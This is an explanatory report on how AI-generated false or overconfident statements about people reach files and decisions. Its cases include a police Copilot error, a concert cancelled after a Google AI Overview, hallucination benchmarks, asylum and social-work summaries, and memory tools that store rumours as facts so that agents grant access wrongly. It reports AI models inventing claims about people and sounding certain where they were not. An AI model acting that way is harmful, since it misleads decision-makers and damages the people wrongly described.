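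The inspectorate's final report followed in September. It recommended that chief constables put robust quality checks around any intelligence product or risk assessment made with AI, and that members of safety advisory groups declare where they have used it (Police Professional, *Government must review public safety at events, says inspectorate*, 2026). West Midlands Police has barred AI from similar intelligence work. With a declaration on the October report, the chair would have known which statements to look up. The declaration would not have helped with the figure of 5,000 officers unless the force had also declared its assumptions.

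### Errors in accounts of the police case

Journalists and officials then wrote their own summaries of the affair, and some contain errors about the people involved. Nothing suggests that a language model wrote any of these summaries.

Jacques (2026), in *'Confirmation bias' influenced WMP's recommendation to ban Maccabi Tel Aviv fans*, reported that Cooke had found the chief constable "compiled inaccurate intelligence using AI". Cooke's letter contains no such finding. It refers to a search by the force, and the committee later concluded that nobody had told the chief constable about Copilot before he gave evidence in January. The article wrongly attributed the force's use of AI to him personally. It appeared in a police trade publication, where a future employer in policing might look.

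Police Professional made a smaller mistake in September, when it reported that Guildford and three others were being investigated for gross misconduct. The IOPC had said that Guildford and only two others may have committed gross misconduct, and that it was investigating two more officers for potential misconduct, a lesser charge.

Accounts of the case also obscured the order of events. The headline in Computing put an AI error "behind" the decision to ban the supporters, and the IOPC stated that the briefing of 24 October "underpinned" the ban. A reader who knew only the IOPC's sentence would wrongly conclude that the invented match came before the ban. The IOPC's wording is defensible if it meant the decision as it stood after the group had reconsidered it.

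All of these errors can also occur when someone shortens a text, as in the recruiter's note about Helen Marsh. The wording of a false statement in a file is therefore poor evidence, on its own, that a chatbot produced it. In the police case, the source was confirmed only when someone inside the force admitted that the statement came from a chatbot.

### Ashley MacIsaac and the cancelled concert

The fiddler Ashley MacIsaac was due to play a concert on 19 December 2025 at the Sipekne'katik First Nation, an Indigenous community north of Halifax, Nova Scotia. The organisers had seen an AI Overview about him, a summary that Google generates in response to a search. They confronted MacIsaac with it and then cancelled the concert, according to a Canadian Press report carried by the radio station CKOM.

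According to MacIsaac's later lawsuit, the summary stated that he had been convicted of sexual assault, luring a child over the internet and assault causing bodily harm, and that he was on the national sex offender registry. MacIsaac has said that the claims came from online articles about another man in Atlantic Canada with the same last name, which would make this a case of mistaken identity. Google has not published how its system produced the text, so his explanation is unconfirmed.

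The First Nation apologised publicly. Gizmodo's *Prominent Canadian Musician Says Gig Was Cancelled After Google AI Overview Wrongly* quotes its representative's words, which MacIsaac passed on. The representative regretted the damage to his reputation, his income and his "sense of personal safety", and invited him to play there another time. Google changed its search results for MacIsaac. Its spokesperson said in general terms that the company uses such mistakes, including when its features "misinterpret web content", to improve its systems.

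Unlike the West Ham match, this claim did harm without entering a report or database. The published accounts describe little between the organisers reading it and deciding to cancel. They showed MacIsaac the summary, so they knew where they had read the claim. Provenance loss therefore can't explain the cancellation, at least in the simple form where nobody remembers the source. The organisers may have mistaken the summary for an ordinary search result that reported what a website had found. Clifton van der Linden, who studies AI misinformation at McMaster University, told the Globe and Mail that search engines were changing from "information navigators to narrators". A list of links would probably have included articles about the other man, perhaps with his first name, age or photograph, and those clues are missing from a summary under MacIsaac's name.

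MacIsaac got a quick correction where he knew of the error. He does not know who else saw the summary and quietly decided not to book him, and an apology from one organiser or a change to Google's results would not reach those people. He told the Canadian Press that he had felt afraid when he went on stage a few days after learning what was in the summary.

In February 2026, MacIsaac sued Google in the Ontario Superior Court of Justice for $1.5 million, arguing that the company was liable for the feature's defective design. The Irish Examiner's *Canadian fiddler sues Google after AI Overview wrongly claimed he was a* reports that he also argued it was liable for "foreseeable republication", meaning that Google should have expected people to repeat what its summary said. As of early May, no court had tested these claims. Powless reported that MacIsaac ended the suit in July, so it won't settle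 who was responsible or how the error arose.

### Which steps have documents behind them

Two cases described earlier also belong with these: Arve Hjalmar Holmen, whom ChatGPT described as a murderer, and James Keene, who is suing Google over its search summaries. The table separates facts established by documents or direct participants from inferences.

| Step | West Ham match | MacIsaac | Holmen | Keene |
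|---|---|---|---|---|
| Generation | Documented by an interviewee and the chief constable's letter; query and answer unpublished | Documented by the organisers' reaction and apology; the cause is MacIsaac's account | Documented by a screenshot without the full conversation | Alleged |
| Copying | Inferred: someone moved the statement from Copilot towards the report | Unclear: the organisers showed him the summary, but may have kept no copy | No copying into another person's file reported | Not established |
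| Storage | Documented in the report of 24 October | Not established | Not established | Not established |
| Reuse | Documented for the report, which reached the group and the press; inferred for the match as a basis of media messages | Not established | Publicity about the error only | Not established |
| Decision | Documented, but the group first gave its advice before the report existed | Documented: the organisers cancelled the concert | None reported | Not established |
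| Correction | Documented in the letters of January 2026 | Documented for the organisers and Google; unknown for other readers | The Decoder could not reproduce the answer; no earlier copy to correct | Alleged to have failed |

Only the police case has a stored document between the chatbot's output and the decision, and the document's link to the decision is weak. MacIsaac's case has the clearest link from a false statement to a loss, but there is no sign that the statement was stored. Neither case fully matches what happened to Helen Marsh, where a file kept a claim without its source and the claim then counted against her.

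None of these cases documents the full sequence from chatbot statement to record to decision, though it is plausible. The police report shows that a chatbot's statement can enter an official record without any mark of its origin, and that several senior people can miss it. The concert case shows that an organiser will act on an AI-generated claim about a person. It is reasonable to expect that both sometimes happen with a personnel or loan file, which outsiders rarely examine.

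### Why some errors come to light

A false claim becomes a public case only if someone notices it, can show it is false, and can get others to listen. Each of these is easier for prominent people, who are more likely to hear what others have read about them and whose denials newspapers will print. MacIsaac is a well-known musician, and the plaintiff in *Walters v. OpenAI*, another defamation suit, is a radio host. Holmen was not a public figure, but the accusation was shocking and a privacy organisation took up his case.

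News coverage can give a misleading impression of who is harmed. Suppose, hypothetically, that chatbots make harmful false statements about 1,000 unknown people and 10 famous ones, and newspapers report one of the unknown people's cases and five of the famous people's. A reader would conclude that the problem mainly affects celebrities, when 99% of the people harmed were unknown.

Errors that are easy to disprove are also over-represented. Anyone can look up whether West Ham played Maccabi Tel Aviv, and that error became the best known in the police report. The claims about flags and taxi drivers were more relevant to how the supporters might behave, but testing them took Dutch officials and several official reports. A false claim that someone has a conviction is also fairly easy to disprove. A chatbot's statement that an applicant "has had difficult relationships with colleagues" is too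 vague for almost any check to disprove, and it would give a journalist little to report.

For a case to be documented, the person affected must also learn the reason for the decision. MacIsaac did because the concert's organisers told him what they had read. An employer who tells a rejected applicant only that the field was strong gives them nothing to dispute, so documented cases are rarest where decision-makers disclose the least.

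The count of AI cases can be too low or too high because it depends on how people explain their errors. If the police interviewee had not mentioned Copilot, the official explanation for the West Ham match might still be a careless Google search, and nobody would list it as an AI case. Someone who misread a source or never checked it can also use "an AI hallucination" as a convenient excuse. If nobody has kept the query and the answer, an outsider can't easily tell whether the explanation is honest.

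Known cases can't be used to estimate how often such errors occur. They leave out most of the errors that drew no attention, and nobody knows how many generated statements about people were accurate, or were wrong but did no harm. The West Midlands inspectors could reconstruct one report because they had recordings, correspondence and the power to ask for more. Measuring how often errors occur would require a random sample of files, including files that nobody has complained about, and tracing each statement about a person back to its source.

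## How often generated statements about people are wrong: tests and official evaluations

Developers and researchers can measure errors without waiting for complaints by asking a model about people whose details they already have and counting the wrong answers. Public bodies have also tested software that summarises interviews and applications.

Error rates depend a lot on the task. A chatbot that answers from its training text or the web can confuse Helen Marsh with someone else of the same name. When the recruiter supplies her résumé and asks for a summary, the facts normally concern the right person, and the likely errors are additions, omissions and changes of meaning. So a low error rate for summaries of supplied documents is weak evidence that web look-ups are accurate.

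### How testers score statements about people

The simplest tests consist of short questions. OpenAI's PersonQA, for example, is a set of questions about people, with answers taken from publicly available facts. A model can answer correctly, answer incorrectly or decline to answer.

Longer answers are harder to score because a biography may be right about a birthplace and wrong about a career. FActScore, a common method, splits a biography into small claims and checks each one against a reference source. "Born in Leeds in 1961, she trained as a nurse" contains three claims. The score is the share of claims that the source supports. *When Generic Prompt Improvements Hurt* (2026) recounts the original result, now of historical interest, that 58% of the claims in ChatGPT's biographies were supported, rising to 66% when the model could consult retrieved documents. The unsupported claims were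 not all false, since a reference source can omit true information.

*Multiple-Prediction-Powered Inference* (2026), a paper on statistical estimation, works in the other direction. It starts from a list of known facts about each of 524 computer scientists and checks whether a biography by Gemini 2.5 Pro is consistent with them:

score = consistent pairs of biography and fact / all pairs of biography and fact

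Checking statements against a list of facts can catch a wrong university or date of birth, but an invented criminal conviction would not lower the model's score unless it conflicted with a fact on the list. FActScore would count the conviction as unsupported, but would give it no more weight than a wrong middle name.

Padding can also distort a score. *Do Factuality Methods Make LLMs More Factual?* (2026) found that VERISCORE, another claim-by-claim method, counts true but irrelevant statements as supported claims. For example, one model's answer about a man called Alexandre Hohagen explained the origins of his first name and surname, then stated that the model had no specific information about him. A biography with two true claims and two false ones scores 50%, but adding four true remarks about the surname would raise the score to 75% without removing either false claim.

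### Why abstaining matters

When a model declines to answer, a recruiter has nothing to copy, but many headline figures don't show how often models decline. AA-Omniscience, a test run by the firm Artificial Analysis, shows how much an error rate depends on the way it is calculated. The test poses 6,000 expert-level questions on subjects such as law and health, according to *OpenAI’s latest model GPT-5.5 tops leaderboards*, so it is not a test about people. The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 tops benchmarks but still hallucinates frequently* reports that GPT-5.5 had the highest accuracy of any model, 57%, and a hallucination rate of 86%.

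Those figures are compatible because the hallucination rate covers only the questions that the model failed to answer correctly. It is the share of those questions on which the model gave a wrong answer when it could have abstained. As a share of all questions, wrong answers come to

0.86 × (1 − 0.57) ≈ 0.37

or 37%. Among the questions that GPT-5.5 tried to answer, about 39% of its answers were wrong. Someone could quote 86%, 39% or 37% for the same performance. Claude Opus 4.7 had a hallucination rate of 36%, so it was much more likely to abstain when it lacked the answer.

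Some tests subtract wrong answers from right ones. This removes the reward for guessing, but models with the same net score can still differ in how many false statements they make, which matters in a personnel file. A model with 50 right answers, 10 wrong and 40 abstentions gets a net score of 40. So does one with 60 right, 20 wrong and 20 abstentions, although it makes twice as many false statements. Anthropic reports a similar change in its model Mythos 5.1, which abstained less often than Mythos 5 on factual questions without web access and gave more right and more wrong answers, for a slightly lower net score.

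When a model answers instead of abstaining, readers can't rely on its tone to tell them whether it is unsure. In tests of another model, Opus 5, Anthropic found a surprising number of cases in which the model answered confidently although Anthropic judged that it was unsure.

### Results with and without web search

Searching the web greatly reduces errors about people who have plenty written about them. OpenAI's *ChatGPT Agent System Card* (2025), a document describing the company's tests of the model, gives PersonQA results for two systems with web access. ChatGPT agent answered 94.3% of questions correctly and 4.3% incorrectly. The older o3 did better, with 96.6% correct and 2.4% incorrect. OpenAI had earlier reported worse results for o3 without web access, which BGR's *ChatGPT o3 Hallucinates More Than o1, And OpenAI Has No Idea Why* described as a step backwards from the previous model.

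Models also made fewer errors in biographies when they could browse the web. OpenAI's *Average Hallucination Rate (Browsing Disabled)*, a chart covering GPT-5 models and some predecessors, shows rates from 3.7% to 37.7% across seven models on FActScore, a test of biographies. OpenAI's *Average Hallucination Rate (Browsing Enabled)* shows rates from 1.0% to 5.7% for five of them. The missing models make the ranges hard to compare, but they don't account for the whole improvement. The five models averaged 3.0% with web access and must have averaged at least 5.5% without it, even if the two missing models had the highest rates. In both charts, every model did worse on biographies than on two other sets of questions, about concepts and objects.

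These figures are more than a year old, and models change every few months. The newer results are less useful for estimating how often statements about people are wrong. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 — August Updates* (2026) reports that GPT-5.6 Sol made roughly 60% fewer factual errors than GPT-5.5 Instant on three sets of difficult prompts: ordinary conversations with many factual claims, conversations in which users had flagged errors, and hard medical, legal and financial questions. None of the sets is specifically about people. OpenAI also warns that the rates don't reflect how often errors occur in normal use, because it chose prompts on which the models were likely to fail.

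The contents lists of OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* and *Addendum to GPT-6 Astra System Card*, published in September and October 2026, each have one heading under hallucinations, for performance in cases that users flagged. Neither has a heading for PersonQA. A test built from users' complaints is a sensible way to find errors that annoy people, but it will tend to miss errors about strangers. Users can flag a false statement about their own town or profession because they know the subject, whereas the recruiter who read about Helen Marsh had no reason to flag anything.

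### Why the results may not apply to a job applicant

Testers need people whose details they can check, so they choose people with a public record. That record also appears in the model's training text and search results. Most job applicants have little public record, so models are more likely to get their details wrong, as with the birthdays in Kalai and colleagues' example. Statements about applicants are also harder to grade. OpenAI's recent tests use a language model with web access to look for errors, and it would find little about an applicant with no public profile.

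Obscurity may well protect someone with a rare name. The default refusal that researchers found in Claude 3.5 Haiku should operate most often for unfamiliar names, and a search that finds nothing may lead the model to report nothing. An applicant with a common name is in a worse position, because a search will find plenty of pages, most of them about other people.

Accuracy tests also tend to use questions that have an answer, whereas a recruiter asks whether there is anything to know about an applicant, and for most applicants there is nothing relevant. Even a low rate of false reports can therefore make a chatbot's warnings unreliable. In an invented example, 20 of 1,000 applicants have a relevant problem, and the chatbot reports all 20 correctly. If it also attributes somebody else's problem to 2% of the other 980, it will produce about 20 false warnings, so about half of its warnings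 will be wrong. The same thing happens whenever real problems are rare. A system that answers 97.6% of PersonQA questions without error could still produce warnings that are mostly false.

Confusion between similar names is common enough to show up in general tests. *FactNet* (2026) asked models about 2,000 facts without giving them any documents, and classified the wrong answers. Confusing related subjects with similar names accounted for 34% of the errors, ahead of mixed-up dates at 28% and distorted numbers at 24%. The subjects included organisations and places as well as people. In an example from *Do Factuality Methods Make LLMs More Factual?*, a model described Rangi Te Kanawa as a New Zealand singer, then gave a clue to the mistake by suggesting that the user might be thinking of Kiri Te Kanawa, the famous soprano.

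A test of the recruiter's problem would use pairs of people who share a name, only one of whom is linked to a court case or scandal. The model would have web access and the details a recruiter has, such as a town and an occupation. The testers would count how often it attributed one person's history to the other, and how often it responded that it could not tell them apart. PersonQA's overall error rate with browsing does not separate mix-ups between people from wrong dates and job titles.

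### Asylum interviews at the Home Office

The Home Office, the UK's interior ministry, interviews people who claim asylum, and the transcript can run to 50 pages or more. In 2024 it tried a language model that summarises the transcript for the official who decides the claim. The Home Office's *Evaluation of AI trials in the asylum decision making process* (2025) covers 334 cases in a test group and 95 in a comparison group. The cases came from two units that were available to take part, so results might differ in other units.

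Technical specialists reviewed every summary before officials used it in the pilot. They removed the 9% they judged to be inaccurate or missing information, and officials handled those cases in the usual way. The Home Office does not say how many summaries the specialists reviewed, but about 30 would have been removed if the logged cases include nearly all of them. It also does not say how many of the removed summaries were inaccurate and how many were incomplete. Both an invented arrest and a missing one are serious in an asylum case, but an official would have to check the transcript for them in different ways.

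Officials in the test group reviewed transcripts 23 minutes faster on average. The Home Office puts this time saving at 32%, which implies that they took about 49 minutes per transcript and the comparison group took about 72. The time saving does not account for the specialists' time.

The Home Office found no sign that the tool made decisions better or worse. Its staff checked the quality of a sample of decisions from each group, and a similar proportion passed. This is reassuring about the tool as the pilot used it, but specialists had already removed the 9% of summaries most likely to cause a bad decision, so the result can't show what officials would have done with them.

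In interviews after the second phase, none of the 11 officials thought a summary had influenced their decisions. But interviews are weak evidence about automation bias, because someone who notices that a summary is misleading them will usually stop relying on it. The Home Office also reports that 23% of users were not fully confident in the summaries that passed the check. If this figure comes from the survey after the first phase, which had 26 responses, it represents six people.

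The designers left references to the transcript out of the summaries to keep the pilot technically simple, and some officials said the summaries saved them little time as a result. A reference such as "question 84" would let an official check a doubtful sentence in a minute. Without one, officials have to search the transcript, which gives them an incentive to accept the sentence unchecked.

The specialists' check seems unlikely to survive in routine use. The Home Office recommends fixing the tool's known limitations before a wider rollout and continuously monitoring accuracy in the rollout's early stages, but it does not commit to checking every summary. The obvious obstacle is time. If a specialist needed more than 23 minutes to compare a summary with its transcript, the check would use up all the time that the tool saved. Checking a sample would be quicker and would show whether the error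 rate was changing, but it would leave most of the faulty summaries in use.

If the rate stayed at 9% and nobody removed the faulty summaries, about one case in eleven would begin with a faulty summary. Officials must still read the transcript, so they might notice the errors. But they presumably save time by reading it faster or less completely, which makes an omission easier to miss. The rate may well be lower today, since the pilot used a 2024 system.

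### What reviewers did with generated summaries in Portugal

Marques, Duarte and colleagues built systems that reviewers used in their daily work on two Portuguese grant schemes (*Leveraging LLMs to Streamline the Review of Public Funding Applications*, 2025). One scheme funds companies that want to expand abroad. Its reviewers have to summarise applications of more than 50 pages, and GPT-4o now drafts the summaries.

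Before deployment, the researchers compared the model's summaries with those that reviewers had written without AI for 50 past applications. The average similarity was 0.77, on a scale where 1 means the two texts match by this measure. They repeated the comparison for 11 current applications, whose reviewers had the tool, and similarity rose to 0.99. Scores based on shared wording rose from below 0.35 to above 0.9.

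Marques and colleagues treat this as an improvement in quality and say that the tool helps reviewers standardise their evaluations. It is at least as likely that reviewers kept the model's draft almost word for word. They may have read it closely and found nothing to correct, or they may have just pasted it in. The figures would look the same either way, and 11 applications is a small sample. But the similarity isn't evidence that the summaries are accurate, because the reviewers' versions were no longer independent of the model's, and any mistake a reviewer left in the draft would have raised the score.

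The other scheme repays homeowners for energy improvements, and its files contain claims about individual people. It received about 80,000 applications with around eleven documents each. GPT-4o reads details such as the buyer's name and the amount on an invoice, and software compares them with the application form. The reviewer sees "No Verification Needed" if they match and "Manual Check" if they differ.

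In a test on 200 samples, 88% of outputs were accurate. Marques and colleagues describe most of the errors as minor or easy to spot, and false matches as rare. Reviewers could skip manual checks for about 76% of fields. This design sensibly directs reviewers to disagreements, but false matches then get the least attention. The share of applicants who appealed fell from 25.8% to 20.4% after the system was introduced. The drop is consistent with fewer mistakes, but comparing two periods can't rule out other causes, such as a change in the mix of claims.

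### Invented text in social workers' records

Many social workers in Britain now use software that records a conversation and drafts the official note. The Ada Lovelace Institute, which researches the effects of data and AI on society, studied these tools in 2025 and published its findings in February 2026. Local Government Lawyer's *AI transcription tools in social work introducing new risks* gives the sample as 39 social workers in 17 local authorities, plus senior staff. *What are the impacts of using AI transcription tools in social care?* is the transcript of a webinar held by CELCIS, a Scottish centre for children's care. In it, Oliver Bruff, a researcher on the project, instead counted 39 interviews in total, most with social workers and the rest with managers and technical experts.

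One social worker reported that a draft said a person had symptoms of suicidal ideation, which nobody had mentioned in the conversation. The social worker removed the passage before the note went into the authority's system. Other interviewees had seen misspelt names or the names of the wrong people. Some drafts discussed the weather or a family's pets when the important matter was that the parents' arguments were distressing a child. Summaries of supplied material can therefore contain invented claims as well as changes of emphasis.

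The story of the invented symptoms has already changed in the retelling. *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a briefing from the Christian campaigning charity CARE, states that official records have contained false warnings of suicidal ideation "in some cases". Bruff described one case, in which the warning never reached the authority's system. There may have been others, but the simplest explanation is that someone dropped this detail when shortening the account.

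All the authorities expected social workers to check the drafts, but how thoroughly they did so varied widely. CASCAIDr (2026), a social care advice organisation, summarises the range as anything from an hour of checking to a few minutes of skimming before pasting. *Scribe and prejudice?* (Parker, 2026), written for the institute, reports that some people spent hours. Bruff said that the most careful social workers went through the text line by line and saved no time. Others spent two minutes looking for glaring errors. In a check that short, a social worker who met six families that day is unlikely to notice an invented symptom in a fluent paragraph.

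No participant told the researchers that errors remained in their own finished records, but several worried about errors in their colleagues' records. Both reports could be honest, since people would have corrected any mistakes they noticed in their own work. But they suggest that asking people about their own work will underestimate the problem.

The study can't show how often this happens. Bruff said this is because each authority evaluates its own tools, and most focus more on time saved than on the quality of the records. Stephen Morgan, who runs social work services in Dumfries and Galloway, told the same webinar that the tool there produces more detailed and accurate records. Staff must edit every note, and their managers do further checks. About 300 people use the tool regularly, and staff in a pilot reported saving up to nine hours a week. Morgan gave no error count, so it is unclear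 how typical either the better records he described or the invented symptoms are.

The number of records that could be affected is growing. CARE cites the institute's finding that 85 local authorities use such tools, and in November the Department of Health and Social Care's *New AI guidance to cut paperwork and free more time for care* (2026) encouraged more care services to adopt AI. Social workers' notes can also reach a judge who decides where a child will live. Hilborne's *Family justice “at risk from AI transcription tools* (2026) reported a warning that the tools were affecting the integrity of written documents and posed significant risks to family justice.

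### Medical notes and police reports

In medicine, similar software listens to a consultation and drafts the patient's notes. Stanciuc (2026), in *AI scribes are getting drug names and diagnoses wrong in NHS records*, reports that Healthwatch England, which represents patients, found tools that had mistranscribed drugs and diagnoses. Twenty-seven of these tools are in use, and none is regulated as a medical device. The finding shows that serious kinds of error occur, but calculating how often would require a count of all the notes that someone had compared with a recording, including those without errors.

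The timing of the comparison would also matter. Comparing the recording with a draft the doctor has not yet read gives the software's error rate. Comparing it with the signed note gives the error rate of the software and the doctor together, which a patient or a life insurer needs because the signed note stays on file. If the clinic deletes the recording after a few weeks, nobody can calculate either rate later.

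Police reports drafted from body-camera audio need the same two measurements and a third comparison, because the recording may not capture what the officer saw. A sentence about a suspect's movements could be faithful to the audio and still be wrong. Disclosure laws for AI-drafted reports could at least help researchers find the reports they need to sample. According to Bruff, some police forces have banned AI transcription from meetings between police, social workers and children because of concerns about accuracy, but a ban doesn't show how many errors prompted it.

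### Comparing the figures

The measurements count different things, and people had checked some of the outputs much more thoroughly than anyone would in ordinary work.

| Evidence | Where the facts came from | What it counted | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| PersonQA, o3, 2025 | Web search | Answers to chosen questions | 2.4% wrong |
| FActScore biographies, seven models | Training text | Errors in biographies | 3.7% to 37.7% |
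| FActScore biographies, five models | Web search | Errors in biographies | 1.0% to 5.7% |
| Home Office pilot, 2024 | Interview transcript | Whole summaries, before use | 9% inaccurate or incomplete |
| Portuguese repayment claims | Applicants' documents | Outputs in 200 test samples | 12% not accurate, mostly minor or easy to spot |
| Ada Lovelace Institute interviews, 2025 | Recorded conversation | Examples that people remembered | No rate |

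The first three rows are benchmarks, which measure error rates on questions their designers chose. The Home Office pilot used real cases, but its specialists changed what officials saw. The interviews uncovered kinds of error that a benchmark designer might not think to include, such as a false sign of suicide risk, but they don't show how common those errors are.

It would be wrong to conclude from the table that summarising an interview is riskier than asking a chatbot about someone. A summary contains many claims, and one bad claim may be enough for a specialist to reject it. If each claim has a chance p of being wrong, and errors are independent, the share of summaries with at least one error among n claims is

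1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

If a summary contains 40 claims, an error rate of only 0.24% per claim would make 9% of summaries faulty. The real figure could be higher if the specialists let small errors pass, or lower because some of the summaries they removed had only left something out. Still, a tool that makes errors in 9% of its summaries could be far more accurate per claim than a chatbot that gets 2.4% of single questions wrong.

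## Experiments on how rewriting and storing remove doubt

Accuracy tests score a statement as the model first writes it. A statement that passes can still mislead people later if someone shortens it, or a program stores it, without the words that showed how doubtful it was. Two papers from June 2026 test this by comparing an original sentence with a language model's version of it. One measures how models change the certainty of sentences they rewrite. The other follows a remark about a person into a program's memory and then to a decision. Neither used real personnel or credit files.

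### Measuring a change in certainty

Suppose a radiologist writes that a shadow on an X-ray "could represent" an infection, and a model rewrites this as "shows an infection". The rewrite keeps the topic but turns a possibility into a diagnosis. *From 'May' to 'Is'*, by researchers at the University of California, Irvine, calls this certainty distortion and measures it as the share of rewrites whose expressed certainty differs from that of the source.

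δ = certainty of the rewrite − certainty of the source

certainty distortion = rewrites where δ is not 0 / all rewrites

A positive δ means the rewrite sounds more certain, and a negative δ means it sounds less certain. A slight change counts as much as a large one. The measure does not depend on whether the claim is true, so even a correct statement can have distorted certainty.

Certainty has no natural unit, so the researchers compared sentences in pairs. A language model, GPT-5.4-mini, received the source and the rewrite, unlabeled, and compared their certainty by choosing one of five answers from "Clearly A" to "Clearly B". It then repeated the comparison with the order reversed. If the two answers favored different sentences, the researchers counted the pair as a tie.

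To check this method, 129 people each judged 20 pairs from a set of 240. They often disagreed about how certain a sentence sounded, with agreement of about 0.25, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. GPT-5.4-mini's answers had a correlation of 0.47 with the average human judgment, compared with 0.34 for a typical participant, so the model is a reasonable substitute for one human reader.

The method also reports some false changes. In an early trial with a simpler prompt, the researchers gave it 100 pairs written to be equally certain, and it reported a change in 13, nine of them towards more certainty. Such errors could account for most of a 12% distortion rate, but not most of a rate of 50% or more.

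### What the models did to science and radiology

The source sentences were 397 findings from scientific papers and 800 sentences from chest X-ray reports. Half of the X-ray sentences were chosen because they contained a word such as "suggests". Five models paraphrased all the source sentences, rewrote the scientific findings as if for the New York Times, and simplified the X-ray sentences for patients.

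| Model | Science, paraphrased | Science, as news | Radiology, paraphrased | Radiology, simplified |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4-nano | 37.5% | 44.3% | 25.8% | 12.5% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 48.1% | 74.8% | 29.1% | 20.1% |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 60.2% | 75.3% | 24.3% | 26.8% |
| Qwen3 8B | 43.1% | 57.7% | 31.1% | 18.2% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 64.0% | 69.3% | 38.3% | 26.0% |

One radiologist wrote that the outline of a patient's heart "appears top normal in size", meaning at the upper end of the normal range. A model rewrote this as "The heart is a normal size." A life insurance underwriter who read only the rewrite would have no reason to ask about the heart.

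In six of the ten combinations of model and subject, increases in certainty were 1.5 to 2 times as common as decreases. In science, GPT-5.4-nano and Llama each raised and lowered certainty about equally often. In radiology, GPT-5.4-nano raised certainty three times as often as it lowered it, while Llama lowered it more often than it raised it.

People inflate findings too. When the researchers applied the same measure to journalists' news reports about these findings, 23.9% differed in certainty from the source. The comparison is rough because the journalists had more context and different aims.

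Most of the five models are small and cheap. The researchers also tested larger models on two of the tasks, with mixed results. Claude Opus 4.7 distorted 55.7% of the news rewrites, compared with 74.8% for Haiku, but GPT-5.4 distorted 46.1%, slightly more than its nano version. Only 15.1% of GPT-5.4's news rewrites sounded more certain than the source, so about 31% must have sounded less certain. Understating certainty can also harm someone. If a court cleared an applicant but the file says the applicant "was reportedly cleared", a reader may still suspect them.

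### Repeated paraphrasing, and what prompts can fix

A statement in an office file may go through several rewrites. To imitate this, the researchers had each model paraphrase its own output five times and compared every version with the original. In science, most of the change came with the first paraphrase. In radiology, the change kept growing. Claude Haiku 4.5 had raised the certainty of 20% of sentences after one paraphrase and 40% after five. Decreases in certainty hardly grew.

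One possible reason is that the radiology sentences started with more markers of uncertainty, 4.8 per 100 words against 1.5 in the scientific findings. If so, repeated summarising will do the most damage to carefully worded notes. But the test used one model rewriting its own output, whereas a personnel file passes between different people and programs, some of which may restore a hedge or check where a claim came from.

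The researchers tried to reduce the distortion by adding instructions to the science prompts to preserve the meaning, not to hallucinate, and to preserve the degree of certainty. Averaged over the five models, distortion fell from 50.6% to 40.1% for paraphrases and from 64.3% to 41.9% for news. The instruction about certainty also made increases and decreases in certainty about equally common. That balance would help someone who cares only about the average of a thousand files, but not an applicant whose "may have" became "did".

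Other groups have found related faults. Peters and Chin-Yee (2025), in *Generalization bias in large language model summarization of scientific research*, examined 4,900 summaries by ten models. The odds of a broad generalisation were nearly five times as high in the models' summaries as in human-written ones, and most models overgeneralised even when the prompt asked for accuracy. Overgeneralising drops the limits on whom a finding applies to, rather than the doubt about whether it is true. Abdulhai, White and colleagues (2026), in *How LLMs Distort Our Written Language*, found that models changed the meaning of people's essays even when asked to correct only the grammar. A chatbot asked to tidy a personnel officer's note may therefore change the note's meaning.

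### Remarks stored in a program's memory

In an assistant with a memory, like the one in Kwon's example of Alice's promotion, a language model reads each conversation, picks out what look like lasting facts and saves them as short sentences. When a later task concerns the same person, the program retrieves those sentences and the assistant relies on them.

*Manufactured Confidence* (Kwon, 2026) tested two products that work this way, mem0 and LangMem, with the same invented employee, Alice. The question was whether she had "admin" access to her employer's systems or only the lower "viewer" level. When given a casual note that Alice had been promoted to admin, both products stored it as a plain fact in all ten trials, while a program that kept messages word for word never did.

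Kwon describes the remark as hedged, but the note contains no "probably" or "I think". The scoring also measured attribution more than doubt. A stored sentence counted as a plain fact if it had no word such as "said" or "noted" and no "user:" label. The word-for-word program put that label on every message. The contrast between 100% and 0% therefore shows that the products left out who made the statement, but it is weaker evidence that they removed doubt.

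Better evidence comes from remarks that were hedged to begin with. In *FACTWASH*, Kwon gave mem0 ten of them. It stored nothing for two, and Kwon's checking program flagged five of the other eight. "Rumor has it Alice now has admin access after the reorg" became a statement that she "was promoted to admin around late July or early August 2026". mem0 left out that this was a rumour and added a date nobody had given. The checking program makes mistakes, and it also flagged one of five remarks that were originally confident. In *Manufactured Confidence*, a third product, Zep, never turned "probably" into a flat fact in 12 attempts, but did so with a rumour in 11 of 12.

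Kwon also tested what happens when a true remark goes out of date. In these invented conversations, someone mentioned early on that Alice was an admin, and she later went back to being a viewer. An AI agent, a program that makes decisions and carries out tasks, used the stored memory to handle access requests. When the conversation also reported the change, both products updated their memories and the agent made no wrong decisions in 16 requests. When the change happened outside the conversation, both kept the old fact, and the agent wrongly granted 11 of 16 requests with mem0's memories and 12 of 16 with LangMem's.

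LangMem's version read "Alice was promoted to admin last week." Without the date of the conversation, anyone who reads that a year later will get both the time of the promotion and Alice's access level wrong. Kwon blames the rewriting for the wrong decisions but reports no word-for-word comparison for these conversations. Storing the original message would also have preserved an outdated claim, so it is unclear how much harm the rewriting added.

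### Flat, attributed and hedged wording

Extraction can remove both the source of a claim and the doubt about it. Kwon tested which loss matters more by giving agents the same false claim about Alice, who was really a viewer, in different words. The test did not use a memory product. The table shows how often each model granted Alice access she should not have had.

| Wording of the claim that Alice is an admin | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Claude Haiku 4.5 | GPT-4o-mini | Qwen 2.5 72B | Llama 3.1 70B |
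|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flat statement | 81% | 81% | 81% | 81% | 81% |
| "a user states" | 81% | 47% | 79% | 81% | 81% |
| "reportedly" | 81% | 81% | 81% | 81% | 68% |
| "probably" | 0% | 0% | 40% | 40% | 24% |
| "rumor has it" | 0% | 0% | 40% | 0% | 0% |
| Recorded but never verified | 0% | 1% | 0% | 0% | 0% |

The figure of 81% recurs because the models treated the false claim as fact, and the remaining requests needed either higher access than the claim gave Alice or no access that she lacked. Across the rows, naming a user as the source made little difference except with Haiku, but most expressions of doubt made a large difference. In a similar test, where an agent approved spending from a budget, naming a source had no effect, and "probably" worked less well.

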